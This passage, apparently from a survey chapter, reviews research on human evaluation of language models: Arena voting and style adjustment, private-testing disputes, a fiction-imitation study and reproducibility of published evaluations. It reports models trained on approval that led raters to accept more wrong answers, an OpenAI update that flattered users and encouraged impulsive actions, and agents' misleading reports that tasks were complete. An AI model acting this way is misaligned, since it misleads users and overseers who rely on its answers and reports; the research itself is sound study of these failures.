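If correctness stayed exactly the same, the published figures imply that most or all of the extra approvals went to wrong answers. When raters start to accept a wrong answer, approvals and mistakes both rise, but when they start to accept a right answer, approvals rise and mistakes fall. The net increase in accepted wrong answers is therefore half the sum of the changes in approvals and mistakes. For programming, this is (14.3 + 14.4) / 2, or about 14 points, which is the entire increase in approval. For the model trained on Arena votes, it is 8.4 of the 9.4 points. For the model trained on judgements of arguments, it is 10.8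 points, more than the increase of 6.0, because raters also accepted fewer right answers.

As a check, Wen and colleagues trained the models again with the true answers as the reward. Correctness rose, and raters' acceptance of wrong answers increased much less than before, so reinforcement learning itself was not the main cause of the earlier increase. However, approval rose only slightly or fell, partly because the question-answering model was not rewarded for better explanations, so someone who looked only at approval would have chosen the wrong training method.

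The raters had three minutes for a passage of 5,000 tokens, which takes around 15 minutes to read at an ordinary pace. Even before training, they were wrong about more than 40% of questions with only two possible answers, when guessing would get half wrong. The experiment shows what can happen when people can't check an answer properly, which is common in practice. Careful readers with plenty of time might be fooled less often.

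Both experiments also used models far less capable than the leading models of late 2026, so the error rates they found don't apply to those newer models. Wen and colleagues used models with 7 billion parameters, and the largest that Hosking and colleagues used had 52 billion. Stronger models should make fewer mistakes, but the mistakes that remain may be harder to find.

### From anonymous votes to a ranking

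Public voting covers much newer models but has no answer key. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known site, which opened in 2023 and is now called Arena. Visitors type any question, see answers from two anonymous models side by side, and vote for one answer, a tie or "both are bad". They learn the models' names only after voting. By January 2024 about 90,000 people had cast 240,000 votes.

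Because a win rate depends on the opponents, the site uses the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each chatbot a score and predicts votes from the difference between two scores. If A has score a and B has score b:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

If A scores 1.2 and its opponent scores 0.7, A should win 1 / (1 + e^(−0.5)), or 62%, of the votes that choose a winner. This is the softmax formula from GPT-2's reward model, applied to two texts instead of four, and the site fits the scores to the votes in the same way.

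The public ranking scales these scores so that a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. A 100-point lead gives a 64% chance of winning, and a 17-point lead gives 52%. Models a few places apart can therefore be almost equally popular.

A single score per chatbot can't show that one chatbot is better than another at poetry but worse at programming, or that it appeals to some voters and annoys others. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) cites evidence that Arena votes don't fit a single score per chatbot. But it reports that more flexible statistical models, which allow for circular preferences (A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A), predict new votes hardly any better.

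Voters mostly agree with experts about which answer is better. Chiang and colleagues found agreement of 73% to 83% between voters and experts, compared with 79% to 90% between two experts. They attributed the gap mainly to factual errors that voters had missed. Hosking and colleagues found that crowd workers also miss factual errors.

Comparisons between answers have also been steadier over time than judgements of whether an answer is good enough. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models that had not changed. In the 14 pairs with many votes in both years, the share of "both are bad" votes rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. Individual voters became harsher, and people who started voting in 2024 were harsher from their first vote than those who started in 2023. But when voters picked a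 winner in 2024, they picked the stronger model as often as before.

A company that tracks only approval could therefore conclude that an unchanged chatbot was getting worse. Chen and colleagues suggest measuring the shift with other unchanged models and subtracting it. This cut the average rise in "both are bad" votes from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month. A steady ranking may still be a poor measure of correctness, for example if voters always favour longer answers.

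### Adjusting for length and formatting

LMSYS, the research group that then ran the site, added style to the Bradley-Terry formula in 2024. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) explains the method. For each vote, the researchers calculated how much longer A's answer was than B's:

length difference = (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

The difference in length between two answers was divided by their combined length, so 520 tokens against 500 gives 0.02, while 40 against 20 gives 0.33. Differences in headings, lists and bold text were calculated in the same way, and all four were put on a common scale. The regression then estimated a coefficient for each feature alongside the models' scores, so a win that length could explain no longer counted fully towards the model's score.

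Length had a coefficient of 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. If the common scale is in standard deviations, as is usual, an answer one standard deviation longer than an equally good answer would win about 56% of the time. The adjustment barely changed the top of the ranking, but some models changed rank considerably.

| Model | No adjustment | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
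|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Adjusting for formatting alone moved Claude 3 Opus further than adjusting for length alone, although LMSYS calls the effects of formatting secondary. One likely reason is that heavily formatted answers also tend to be long. Leaving length out of the formula raised the coefficient for lists from 0.031 to 0.111, so the higher figure includes some of the effect of length.

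The adjusted ranking may still be wrong, because answer lengths weren't assigned at random. A long answer may win because it explains its reasoning or covers more of the question, in which case the adjustment would penalise a model for being helpful. LMSYS acknowledges this and proposed randomised trials. Hosking and colleagues found that their raters preferred longer answers only until the text became repetitive.

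Operators have continued to find such effects with newer models. In 2025, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* extended the adjustment to emojis and to how positive an answer sounds, after the team noticed that recent models were more emotionally expressive. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a rival ranking that adjusts for length, formatting and loading time.

Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that style affected votes differently when chatbots searched the web, so the site used unadjusted scores for search from August 2025. In May 2026 Arena began to count votes from ordinary chats in which users unexpectedly saw two answers. These users favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose chatbot they had just been using. They may have become used to that chatbot's style, or the company's answer may have fitted the earlier conversation better.

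### Private testing and the operators' reply

Developers can test several unreleased versions of a model on the site and release the one with the highest score. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) counted 27 private versions that Meta tested before releasing Llama 4 in 2025. Several of the authors worked at Cohere, whose models competed on the site.

A version's score reflects both its real popularity and some chance, so choosing the highest of many scores is likely to favour a lucky version. To demonstrate this, the researchers secretly submitted the same model twice. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models ranked between them.

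*Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, from the site's operators, who had by then renamed it LMArena, points out that the two scores had overlapping margins of error, each around 20 points. This is correct, so the gap is not evidence of a fault in the scoring. But it doesn't answer the criticism about selection, because a developer who may publish only the higher score, 1069, still benefits from the noise.

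The size of the benefit is less clear. Singh and colleagues report a simulated gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in a summary, but about 50 points from 20 versions in the main text. LMArena replied that the result depends on how much the simulated versions differ, which the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. Against an equally popular model, 11 points would raise the expected win rate from 50% to less than 52%, and 100 points to 64%.

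Votes cast after release gradually remove the benefit of luck, as LMArena says, but they don't remove a real advantage in pleasing voters. Two different versions of another Cohere model scored 1097 and 1059, and part of that gap may have been real. LMArena considers it good that testing helps developers find their best version. That is true if voters prefer better answers, but if they prefer longer or more charming ones, private testing helps developers find the version that benefits most from that preference.

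Llama 4 illustrates the problem. Willison (2025) quotes the site's operators as saying that Meta's entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and that Meta should have made this clearer. The operators then added the publicly available version to the site separately and changed their policies.

Singh and colleagues also thought that only some companies knew they could test many versions. LMArena replied that its policy had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could test many versions if the site had capacity. In another experiment, Singh and colleagues raised a model's win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% by fine-tuning it on data from the site. But a language model judged that test, on 500 fixed questions, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement human voters would have noticed.

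Since September 2025 the site has labelled the score of a privately tested model "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive. *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, which sets out Arena's rules as of April 2026, still lets developers test several versions and receive the results privately. The label addresses the effect of luck on scores, but the site has not met its critics' main demand, which is to publish every version's score.

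### Flattery in a released model

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and three days later it began to withdraw the update. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the new version was sycophantic, flattering users, confirming their doubts, fuelling their anger and encouraging impulsive actions.

The update had added a training reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this reward and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. It explains that users' ratings can favour agreeable answers.

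Before release, automatic evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none of the formal tests measured flattery. The company trusted the users' response over the testers' doubts and later called this the wrong decision.

This account comes from the company itself, and several changes took effect at once, so it doesn't show how much of the flattery came from the ratings. The trial is more direct evidence about preferences, since real users reacted favourably to the flattering model.

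A user rates an answer moments after reading it. Someone thinking of quitting a job may enjoy hearing that it is a brave decision, click thumbs-up, and regret quitting months later. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement about the update, says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Flattery is also easier to notice over many conversations than in one, just as the smiles in GPT-2's happy stories are easier to notice over many stories.

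### What preferences measure, and how to reduce the errors

User preferences still contain information that a test of correctness would miss. Raters strongly penalised refusals, and refusing a reasonable request is useless even if every sentence in the answer is true. The question-answering model that Wen and colleagues trained on true answers chose the correct answer more often, but its explanations often left raters unsure. People who need to act on an answer have good reason to want a better explanation. OpenAI also still considers user feedback useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

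People can find many of the errors they would otherwise miss when they work under better conditions. The correct answers in the question-answering task came from groups of three to five people with no time limit. The researchers who carefully checked chatbot answers in 2023 found several times as many factual errors as the crowd workers did.

Extra effort helps raters judge correctness only if they spend it on the right checks. The programming raters were experienced, worked for a bonus and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, but they still accepted more wrong ones. In the pilot study, students wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The benchmark had about 34 tests per problem, written by people with no time limit, and these caught errors that the simple tests missed. Raters judging programs should therefore get a thorough set of tests, just as raters judging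 factual answers should get reliable sources and time to read them.

The order of the questions may help too. When Hosking and colleagues asked people to look for specific errors before giving an overall score, the scores were more closely related to those errors. This is easy to do, but the overall score then no longer shows what users would have cared about on their own. An evaluation that needs both error judgements and an unprompted overall score should ask separate groups, as that experiment did.

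Arena has added rankings that depend less on a quick vote. Since June 2026 it has ranked AI agents partly by what users do, such as downloading a file or asking the agent to try again. An index from October 2026 checks for failures such as false attribution and agents' misleading reports that a task is complete. Its Expert ranking, from November 2025, uses the hardest 5.5% of users' questions, selected for depth and precision. Arena does not select voters for this ranking by their knowledge, so they may still be unable to tell whether an answer is right.

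## Literary fiction: fine-tuned and prompted models compared

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, tested whether people who have studied for years to write and judge fiction prefer the same prose as lay readers, and whether fine-tuning a model changes either group's preference. The latest version, from 2026, has 516 lay readers instead of 131 and changes one of the paper's conclusions.

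### Imitations by writers and models

The researchers hired 28 writers, nearly all students or graduates of leading American master's programmes in creative writing. The writers imitated 50 well-known authors, from Virginia Woolf to Sally Rooney, in excerpts of 200 to 450 words. For each author, they received 20 sample excerpts, a description of the author's style and a detailed summary of a real passage. They had to turn the summary back into prose. Three writers imitated each author, earning $75 per excerpt with no deadline.

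The prompted models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which had no extra training on the authors' books. They received the same instructions, and each wrote one excerpt per author.

For 30 living authors, the researchers also fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on each author's complete works. They bought the e-books, split them into passages of 250 to 650 words and had GPT-4o summarise each one. They then trained each copy to write the passages from their summaries. They left out the passage the writers had imitated so that the model couldn't learn it. Each fine-tuned model wrote one excerpt, and readers compared it with all three human excerpts for that author.

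The researchers also replaced any excerpt from the fine-tuned models that copied the original or left out part of the summary. They then had GPT-4o correct grammar, spelling and "any other awkward construction". The human excerpts apparently had no such correction, since one printed in the paper still contains "fanatasizing". A reader who penalises small mistakes would therefore have had a reason, unrelated to the model's training, to prefer its text.

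### The judges and their questions

The 28 writers also served as the expert judges, but never judged their own work. The lay readers came from Prolific, had college degrees and were born in the United States or Britain. Three experts and about 20 lay readers judged each pair of excerpts.

To judge quality, readers saw one human and one AI excerpt and chose the better written, considering coherence, fluency and effectiveness. To judge style, they also saw the real author's passage and chose the excerpt closer to it in voice. Readers were not told who had written each excerpt, and the researchers randomised the order of the pairs and which excerpt appeared on the left. Readers had to justify each choice in a few sentences with evidence from the text.

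The researchers excluded readers who spent less than 30 seconds on a comparison. This limit is lenient, since reading two 450-word excerpts in 30 seconds would mean reading 1,800 words a minute. They also ran the written explanations through an AI detector and excluded anyone who had used a chatbot to write them.

### Odds ratios and what they mean

| Readers' choice | Experts: odds ratio | Experts who chose AI | Lay readers: odds ratio | Lay readers who chose AI |
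|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted models, style | 0.16 | 29% | 1.06 | 51% |
| Prompted models, quality | 0.13 | 27% | 1.82 | 57% |
| Fine-tuned models, style | 8.16 | 74% | 16.65 | 80% |
| Fine-tuned models, quality | 1.87 | 58% | 5.42 | 70% |

An odds ratio above 1 means that readers favoured the AI excerpts, and one below 1 that they favoured the human ones. The figures look more dramatic than the percentages because of how the researchers set up the calculation. If readers choose the AI excerpt with probability p, its odds of winning are p / (1 − p), and the human excerpt's odds are (1 − p) / p. The published ratio divides one by the other:

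odds ratio = (p / (1 − p))²

The probability p comes from the square root of 8.16, which is 2.86. Experts therefore chose the fine-tuned model's excerpt 2.86 times for every time they chose the human one, so p is 2.86 / 3.86, or 74%. Chakrabarty and colleagues call this an "8-fold preference", which a reader could easily take to mean 89%. For the prompted models, the formula is only approximate because the percentages in the table are averages over the three models.

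The average also hides a large difference between the prompted models. On quality, experts chose GPT-4o and Gemini only 19% of the time but Claude 43%, and Claude's margin of error includes 50%. Fine-tuning raised GPT-4o from 19% to 58%, although the fine-tuned comparison covered only 30 of the 50 authors. Chakrabarty and colleagues argue that AI writing has not improved over time, so they expect their results to hold for later models. The gap between Claude and GPT-4o is a reason to doubt that expectation, since the choice of model mattered even among models from 2024.

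Lay readers slightly preferred the prompted models' writing to trained writers' work, and fine-tuning increased their preference. The first version of the paper reported that experts and lay readers agreed once the models were fine-tuned. In the latest version, lay readers favour the fine-tuned models significantly more than experts do. Lay readers' preference for the fine-tuned models on quality rose from about 61% to 70% between versions, and the margins of error don't overlap, so the result seems to depend partly on which lay readers took part.

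### Experts agreed, in both directions

Chance-corrected agreement (Fleiss' kappa) was much higher among experts than among lay readers. Experts' kappa was 0.58 on style and 0.41 on quality for the prompted models, and 0.54 on style and 0.67 on quality for the fine-tuned models. Lay readers' kappa was between 0.08 and 0.26 throughout.

Experts agreed strongly (0.67) on which excerpt in a pair was better, but whether they chose the AI or the human one varied from pair to pair, so the overall preference was only 58%. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026), a companion paper on the same excerpts, reports that the majority of experts preferred the fine-tuned model for 62% of pairs. These three figures imply that all three experts chose the AI excerpt for about 43% of pairs and the human excerpt for about 32%.

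This makes the 58% less certain than it appears. The paper's range of 52% to 64% accounts for variation among readers but not among texts. If the 90 pairs are also treated as a sample, the margin is at least nine points either way, and probably wider because each AI excerpt appears in three pairs, so the true figure could be 50%. Fine-tuning clearly removed the experts' preference for human writing, but the evidence that it reversed that preference on quality is weak. The reversal on style, at 74%, holds even with the wider margin.

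Lay readers' preference for the fine-tuned model is consistent across authors. When the researchers pooled all readers, seven-eighths of whom were lay, the fine-tuned model won more than half of the quality judgements for 28 of the 30 authors.

### What fine-tuning changed in the text

AI detectors flagged far fewer excerpts from the fine-tuned models than from the prompted ones. Pangram, a commercial detector, flagged 97% of the prompted models' excerpts, 3% of the fine-tuned models' excerpts (one excerpt in 30) and none of the human ones. GPTZero, another detector, flagged 91% of the prompted models' excerpts and none of the others.

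Stock phrases were part of the difference. The researchers had a Claude model list possible clichés in each excerpt, and two of the researchers independently checked its lists. They counted only the phrases both accepted and calculated what share of the excerpt's words these made up. This share had a correlation of 0.60 with Pangram's score, while the number of adjectives, a rough measure of how dense the description is, had a correlation of only 0.10.

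When the AI text came from prompted models, experts tended to reject excerpts that the detector flagged. In these comparisons, the researchers' statistical model predicts that an expert judging quality would choose an excerpt with a detector score of 0.1 69% of the time, and one with a score of 0.9 only 31% of the time. After fine-tuning, a high score no longer made an excerpt less likely to be chosen. Chakrabarty and colleagues conclude that preferences reversed because fine-tuning had removed the features that made AI text recognizable, such as clichés.

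Their own figures support this only in part. They estimated how much of the link between detector scores and experts' choices their measured features explained. Clichés accounted for 16% and three features together for 25%, leaving three-quarters unexplained.

The link between Pangram scores and experts' preferences is also weak evidence. Pangram scored nearly every human excerpt close to 0 and nearly every prompted excerpt close to 1, so finding that experts disliked high scores is almost the same as finding that they preferred the human excerpts. In the comparison with fine-tuned models, nearly all the scores were close to 0, which left little variation to study. A better test would be to edit the clichés out of the prompted excerpts and see whether experts changed their minds.

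Experts may also have rejected the prompted excerpts because they recognised them as machine-written. Some frequent users of ChatGPT identify its articles very reliably. Several of the 21 writers whom Chakrabarty and Dhillon interviewed afterwards had thought they could recognise AI writing, and one said that "you want to always be picking the person". If experts were guessing whether a person or a machine wrote each excerpt, the prompted comparison wasn't fully blind even with the names hidden, and fine-tuning may have helped partly by making the guess harder. Asking readers for this guess after each choice would have shown how much it mattered.

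The experts' written reasons suggest that they also found real faults in the prompted model's writing. One summary, taken from a story by Tony Tulathimutte, describes a man named Kant who comes out as gay by email. The prompted GPT-4o compared the email's possible subject lines to tarot cards and the following weeks to "an overcooked spaghetti noodle". All three experts preferred the human excerpt, and each complained about at least one of these comparisons. The fine-tuned model wrote in a crude, jokey voice full of internet slang, and all three experts preferred its version to the same human excerpt. They praised the voice, so the avoidance of clichés can't fully explain their choice.

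### When detail counts against a text

Expert readers of fiction like physical detail, but they object when a writer adds too much or explains what the detail means. Descriptiveness can look like an easy target for training because details can be counted. OpenAI's raters in 2019 had to judge how many physical details a continuation contained as well as how vivid they were.

Two experts judged a pair of excerpts in the style of Annie Ernaux, in which a girl and her father eat in an expensive restaurant. Both criticised the excerpt that explained the characters' discomfort. They preferred the one in which the narrator watches another girl eating yogurt and remarks, "I didn't know what yogurt was," which conveys the difference in class without explaining it. In another pair, both experts chose the excerpt that gave a performance artist "strings of beads" over one that mentioned only her profession.

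More description did not improve the prompted GPT-4o's account of Kant. One expert appreciated how specific it was but found the imagery "difficult to stomach". The expert said that the best sentences of the human excerpt had no metaphors and still gave a much clearer picture of Kant's life.

Two imitations of the Korean novelist Han Kang show how counting images could mislead. Both describe a woman giving birth alone in winter. Claude's version has at least six similes, including steam "like ghostly breath" and an umbilical cord "purple-blue like twilight". The fine-tuned model's version has one, a newborn "as thin as a rat", and otherwise describes what the woman does, such as filling her biggest rice bowl with water. A rater told to choose the most vividly descriptive text might well pick Claude's, and a program that counted images would certainly do so. Yet readers chose the fine-tuned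 version over the human excerpts 89% of the time for quality and 96% for style.

A model trained to maximise descriptiveness could therefore improve at its task while writing worse prose. Asking raters whether each detail is useful would be closer to what experts value, but usefulness is a matter of judgement, so raters would probably agree on it less than on the number of details.

### Does the split between experts and lay readers recur?

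Chakrabarty and Dhillon found that lay readers and experts gave different reasons for their choices. Lay readers mostly praised writing that flowed well and was easy to follow. Experts wrote longer explanations, averaging 126 words to the lay readers' 79, and discussed the narrator's point of view, imagery and sentence structure. One lay reader complained about the "unbearably long" sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, who was famous for writing long sentences. Another had to reread the fine-tuned model's version of the Kant story, which the experts had admired.

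The wording of the quality question may have widened the gap. Its criteria included coherence and fluency but not originality, so lay readers who rewarded smooth prose were following the instructions. At least one expert did the same and later worried about having looked "primarily for just readability".

In *The Reader is the Metric*, Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025) looked for the same split in five earlier datasets, with 1,471 stories and 101 readers. They measured 17 features of each story, such as sentence length, variety of vocabulary and changes of emotion. For each reader, they trained a program to predict which of two stories the reader had scored higher, then checked which features the predictions relied on. Readers fell into two groups. One, mainly lay readers, gave most weight to readability and richness of language. The other, mainly experts, gave more weight to how themes developed,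 variety of expression and changes in sentiment.

This supports the idea that the groups have different priorities, but the method measures only how much a feature matters, not whether readers want more or less of it, so it couldn't show whether experts see rich description as a flaw. The experts and lay readers also judged different stories. In two of the datasets, critics and other literary experts compared AI stories with work by professionals, including stories from the *New Yorker*. In another, business students compared AI stories with synopses by average writers. Experts might have preferred the human texts simply because those texts were better.

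Chakrabarty and colleagues avoided this problem by showing experts and lay readers the same pairs. In the earlier comparison of English teachers and crowd workers, much of the gap closed once crowd workers saw human and machine stories side by side. Here lay readers also saw both texts, but they still disagreed with the experts about the prompted models, so a lack of comparison can't fully explain why the two groups judge differently.

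Lay readers also favoured AI writing in other recent tests. General readers in the Villanova experiment rated ChatGPT's short stories above human ones, and Chakrabarty and colleagues cite a blind 2026 *New York Times* quiz in which 54% of over 86,000 participants preferred the AI passages to the human ones. People chose to take the quiz, so they may not be typical readers. There is less evidence on experts, and none of the datasets that Marco and colleagues used had experts judge a model fine-tuned on one author's complete works. The finding that fine-tuning leads experts to favour AI writing therefore depends on 28 people and 30 AI excerpts.

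### Length, authors and incentives

A 450-word excerpt can't show whether a writer can build a plot or develop a character. Chakrabarty and Dhillon argue that a short excerpt isolates voice and style, which a writer must sustain in any longer work, and that people already assemble whole books from short AI passages. But a reader who enjoys a voice for one page may tire of it over 300. One of the writers they interviewed also thought that first impressions count for more in "short pieces deprived of context", which would favour polished text. Chakrabarty and Dhillon accept that their results don't extend to long works.

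The choice of authors may have helped the models, because the researchers picked authors with distinctive styles, which may be easier to learn than plain ones. Readers chose the fine-tuned model's style 99% of the time for Roxane Gay but only 18% for Tulathimutte. His small output of two books probably doesn't explain the low figure, because the amount of training text had no detectable effect across the 30 authors. Some of the original passages may also have been in GPT-4o's earlier training data, since developers commonly train language models on books. The researchers found little overlap in wording with the originals, which rules out extensive copying, but the model could still have learned the content of the scenes.

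The task also tested imitation, which good writers aren't always good at. Chakrabarty and Dhillon point out that imitation is a traditional part of a writer's training and that their writers could choose whom to imitate, but they concede that the writers may not have been very good at it. The models also had far more material, because fine-tuning used on average 583 times as many tokens as the instructions contained. Readers didn't compare the quality of the AI excerpts with that of the real author's passage, because they might have recognised the passage or found it online. The results therefore show that a fine-tuned model can imitate Han Kang better than trained writers who had 20 samples of her work, but not that it writes as well as she does.

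Payment could have affected both the writing and the judging. The writers received a generous $75 for at most 450 words and could take as long as they liked. Still, one of them described the task as labour done for money under time constraints, and Chakrabarty and Dhillon acknowledge that pay may not produce a writer's most creative work. Experts earned at least $75 for judging ten pairs, while lay readers earned about $15 an hour and had less reason to read closely. Carelessness could explain some of the lay readers' low agreement, but people clicking at random would not have chosen the fine-tuned models' style 80% of the time.

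## Repeating published human evaluations

Nearly every result so far comes from an experiment run only once, so different raters might have given a different answer. ReproHum, a British-funded project with about 20 partner laboratories, repeats published human evaluations with new raters to test whether the results change.

### Missing details and lost files

*Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2023) describes how the project looked for evaluations to repeat. The researchers searched one leading conference and one journal in language technology and found 177 papers from 2018 to 2022 that mentioned "human evaluation" and "participants". They excluded 61, some because the raters had to be doctors or would have cost more than $2,000. Of the other 116, fewer than 5% gave enough public information for another team to repeat the evaluation.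 In 59 of the 116, even the number of raters was unclear.

The team then emailed the 116 papers' authors. Only 39% replied, and 20 authors sent enough information to continue. After further rounds of questions, the team had every detail it needed for 15 papers, or 13% of the total. When authors replied but couldn't help, the most common reason was that they had since left their posts, usually as graduate students, and hadn't kept the files.

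The 13% figure measures documentation. A poorly documented evaluation may still have reached the right conclusion, but nobody can check that conclusion by repeating the evaluation.

### Errors in all six chosen experiments

The team chose six experiments from the well-documented papers, with a balance of design features. In 2023 it found faults in five of them. *Common Flaws in Running Human Evaluation Experiments in NLP* (Thomson, Reiter and Belz, 2024) reported at least one fault in each of the six. It doesn't name the papers, partly because such mistakes probably occur in every researcher's work at some point.

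In one experiment, the program that counted factual errors kept only the last error in each sentence, so a sentence with three errors counted as having one. In another, raters had to type their scores for a text's sentences as a comma-separated list, and some typed two scores for three sentences. One team based its results only on the rater it considered most experienced. One paper reported 50 texts for each of two conditions when there were 50 in total.

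Some errors may not have affected the original results. One published script would have shown raters one system's texts twice and another's not at all. The authors said they introduced this mistake when they tidied up the code after the experiment.

The clearest example of a harmful rule comes from a seventh experiment, where the researchers discarded any score more than one median absolute deviation (a measure of the scores' typical distance from the median) from the median. Suppose four raters score a sentence 1, 1, 2 and 0. The rule discards the 2 and the 0, leaving two raters who appear to agree perfectly. The usual cut-off of three deviations would have kept all four scores. Thomson and colleagues discovered the rule only because they recalculated the results from the raw ratings and got different numbers. Recalculating from the raw ratings could also resolve the conflicting credibility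 scores for GPT-2.

### How a repetition works

Each repetition covers one quality, such as readability, on one set of texts. The laboratory keeps the original texts, question and answer options, and usually the number of raters. If a detail is missing, the project's coordinators approve a substitute, and every laboratory repeating that experiment uses it. The raters are new, and the project sets their pay by its own rules. Laboratories don't discuss their work with one another until they have finished.

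Belz (2025), in *QRA++*, sets out how to compare the results. The first measure is the coefficient of variation, which expresses the spread of a system's scores across runs as a percentage of their mean:

CV* = 100 × (1 + 1/(4n)) × s / m

Here n is the number of runs, including the original, m is the mean score, and s is the standard deviation, corrected for small samples. With two runs, CV* is almost exactly the difference between the scores divided by their mean.

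*The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2025) includes a repetition of an evaluation of Yao and colleagues' system, which wrote questions and answers about children's stories. Five people had rated the readability of the questions and answers from 1 to 5. The average was 4.71 in the original and 3.85 in the repetition. Because the scale starts at 1, the calculation first subtracts 1 from each average, leaving 3.71 and 2.85. The difference between these, 0.86, is 26.2% of their mean, 3.28, or 26.1% after small-sample corrections. Belz and colleagues call values up to about 10% good, from 10% to about 30% medium, and anything higher poor.

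CV* depends on how researchers express a result. If raters find errors in 16% of texts in one run and 57% in the next, CV* is 112. Reporting the same results as the share of texts without errors, 84% and 43%, lowers CV* to 64.

The other two measures concern the comparison between systems. They are the correlation between the original and new scores, and the share of pairs of systems that come out in the same order. The second shows most directly whether the original conclusion holds. In the readability experiment, the new raters also gave lower scores to a rival system and to human-written questions. All three stayed in the same order and the correlation was 0.99, so the original conclusion held despite the lower scores.

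An unchanged order is only weak evidence when there are few systems. Three systems with random scores would keep their order one time in six.

### Successes and failures in 2025

The 2025 results cover eight repetitions of six experiments. Some of the "systems" in the table are human-written texts, which raters judged along with the machine-written ones.

| What raters judged | Systems | Raters per repetition | Mean CV* | Pairs in the original order |
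|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informativeness of summaries | 4 | 7 | 1.1 | 6 of 6 |
| Whether paraphrases kept the meaning | 4 | 120 | 4.1 | 6 of 6, in two laboratories |
| Readability of questions and answers | 3 | 5 | 25.9 | 3 of 3 |
| Whether restyled sentences kept the meaning | 6 | 6 | 29.9 | 6 of 15 |
| Overall quality of summaries | 2 | 4 | 33.9 | 1 of 1 in one laboratory, 0 of 1 in another |
| Factual errors in definitions | 3 | 2 | 58.7 | 1 of 3 |

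Hosking and Lapata's paraphrase experiment is the most convincing success, because two laboratories repeated it separately. Raters chose which of two paraphrases was closer in meaning to the original, and each system received a score from −100 to 100. The four systems scored 58, −6, −12 and −39 in the original experiment. One laboratory got 57, −3, −9 and −46, and the other got 57, 1, −13 and −45.

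Part of this stability comes from using comparisons, in which a strict panel can't lower every score as the new readability raters did. The informativeness experiment had the same advantage, since its raters picked the best and worst of four summaries.

Having raters compare summaries didn't produce consistent results in the experiment on overall quality, which had four raters and fewer than 70 pairs. The original average ranks were 1.38 and 1.57, where 1 is best. One laboratory found 1.27 and 1.33. The other found 1.49 and 1.46, which reverses the order, but by a margin equivalent to only one or two pairs.

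The experiment on factual errors clearly failed to replicate. August and colleagues had two people check computer-written definitions of scientific terms for errors, using the internet if they wished. Both raters found an error in 16% of one system's definitions, 33% of another's and 67% of a third's. In the repetition, the figures were 57%, 51% and 54%, so the large differences between the systems disappeared.

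This could not be seen from how often the raters agreed. The two original raters disagreed on 19% to 22% of each system's definitions, and the two new raters on about 21% to 27%. (This is the share that at least one rater marked minus the share that both marked.) Each pair was fairly consistent, but the two pairs seem to have had different standards. Language models that checked the definitions ranked the systems in the original order, so the new raters may have been the unusual pair, but the models could also have made the same mistakes as the original raters.

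Two other laboratories had earlier repeated the fluency ratings for the same research on definitions, each also using two raters. Both times, the three systems ranked in the same order as in the original. Two raters may be enough to rank systems whose fluency clearly differs, but may be far too few to check scientific facts.

The results for the restyled sentences show why the share of matching pairs should be interpreted carefully. Five of the six systems originally scored between 85 and 91 out of 100, and the sixth scored 70. Four of the five pairs that include the sixth system kept their order, compared with only two of the ten pairs among the other five. Small changes in score can easily reorder systems that are nearly tied, but they don't explain all of the reordering here, because the highest score fell from 90 to 46, which put that system last.

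### Three years of repetitions

The project's results from 2023 to 2025 cover 26 experiments. By the thresholds of 10 and 30, CV* was good in eight, medium in 13 and poor in five. Belz and colleagues expected the 2025 round to be the last.

Experiments with more raters tended to give more similar results when repeated. CV* was below 23 in 13 of the 14 experiments with at least seven raters. The average CV* was 16.4 for comparisons and 23.1 for direct ratings. Seven of the nine experiments with a CV* below 11 gave raters at most three possible answers.

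The two worst results came from asking raters to count things, but the reason may have more to do with CV* than with counting. In one study, counts of the facts in a text that the data supported had a CV* of 12, while counts of the facts that the data contradicted had a CV* of 85. Contradictions were probably rarer, so a small change in their count would be a large percentage change.

How closely results are reproduced can also vary between criteria within a single study. Belz describes a repetition of an experiment on news headlines in which the ranking of three systems by overall quality reversed completely, while the ranking by social acceptability kept two of the three pairs of systems in the same order.

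### One name, many qualities

Papers that report on "fluency" often measure different things, even though they may look like repetitions of one another. In *Twenty Years of Confusion in Human Evaluation*, Howcroft, Belz and colleagues (2020) examined 165 papers on text generation from 2000 to 2019, which contained 478 evaluations of single qualities. The papers used 204 names for what Howcroft and colleagues judged to be 71 distinct qualities.

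"Fluency" had 15 meanings, including grammatical correctness, readability, how human a text sounded, and combinations of these. The same quality also had several names. Papers that measured how good a text was overall, in both form and content, called this "fluency", "readability" or "quality".

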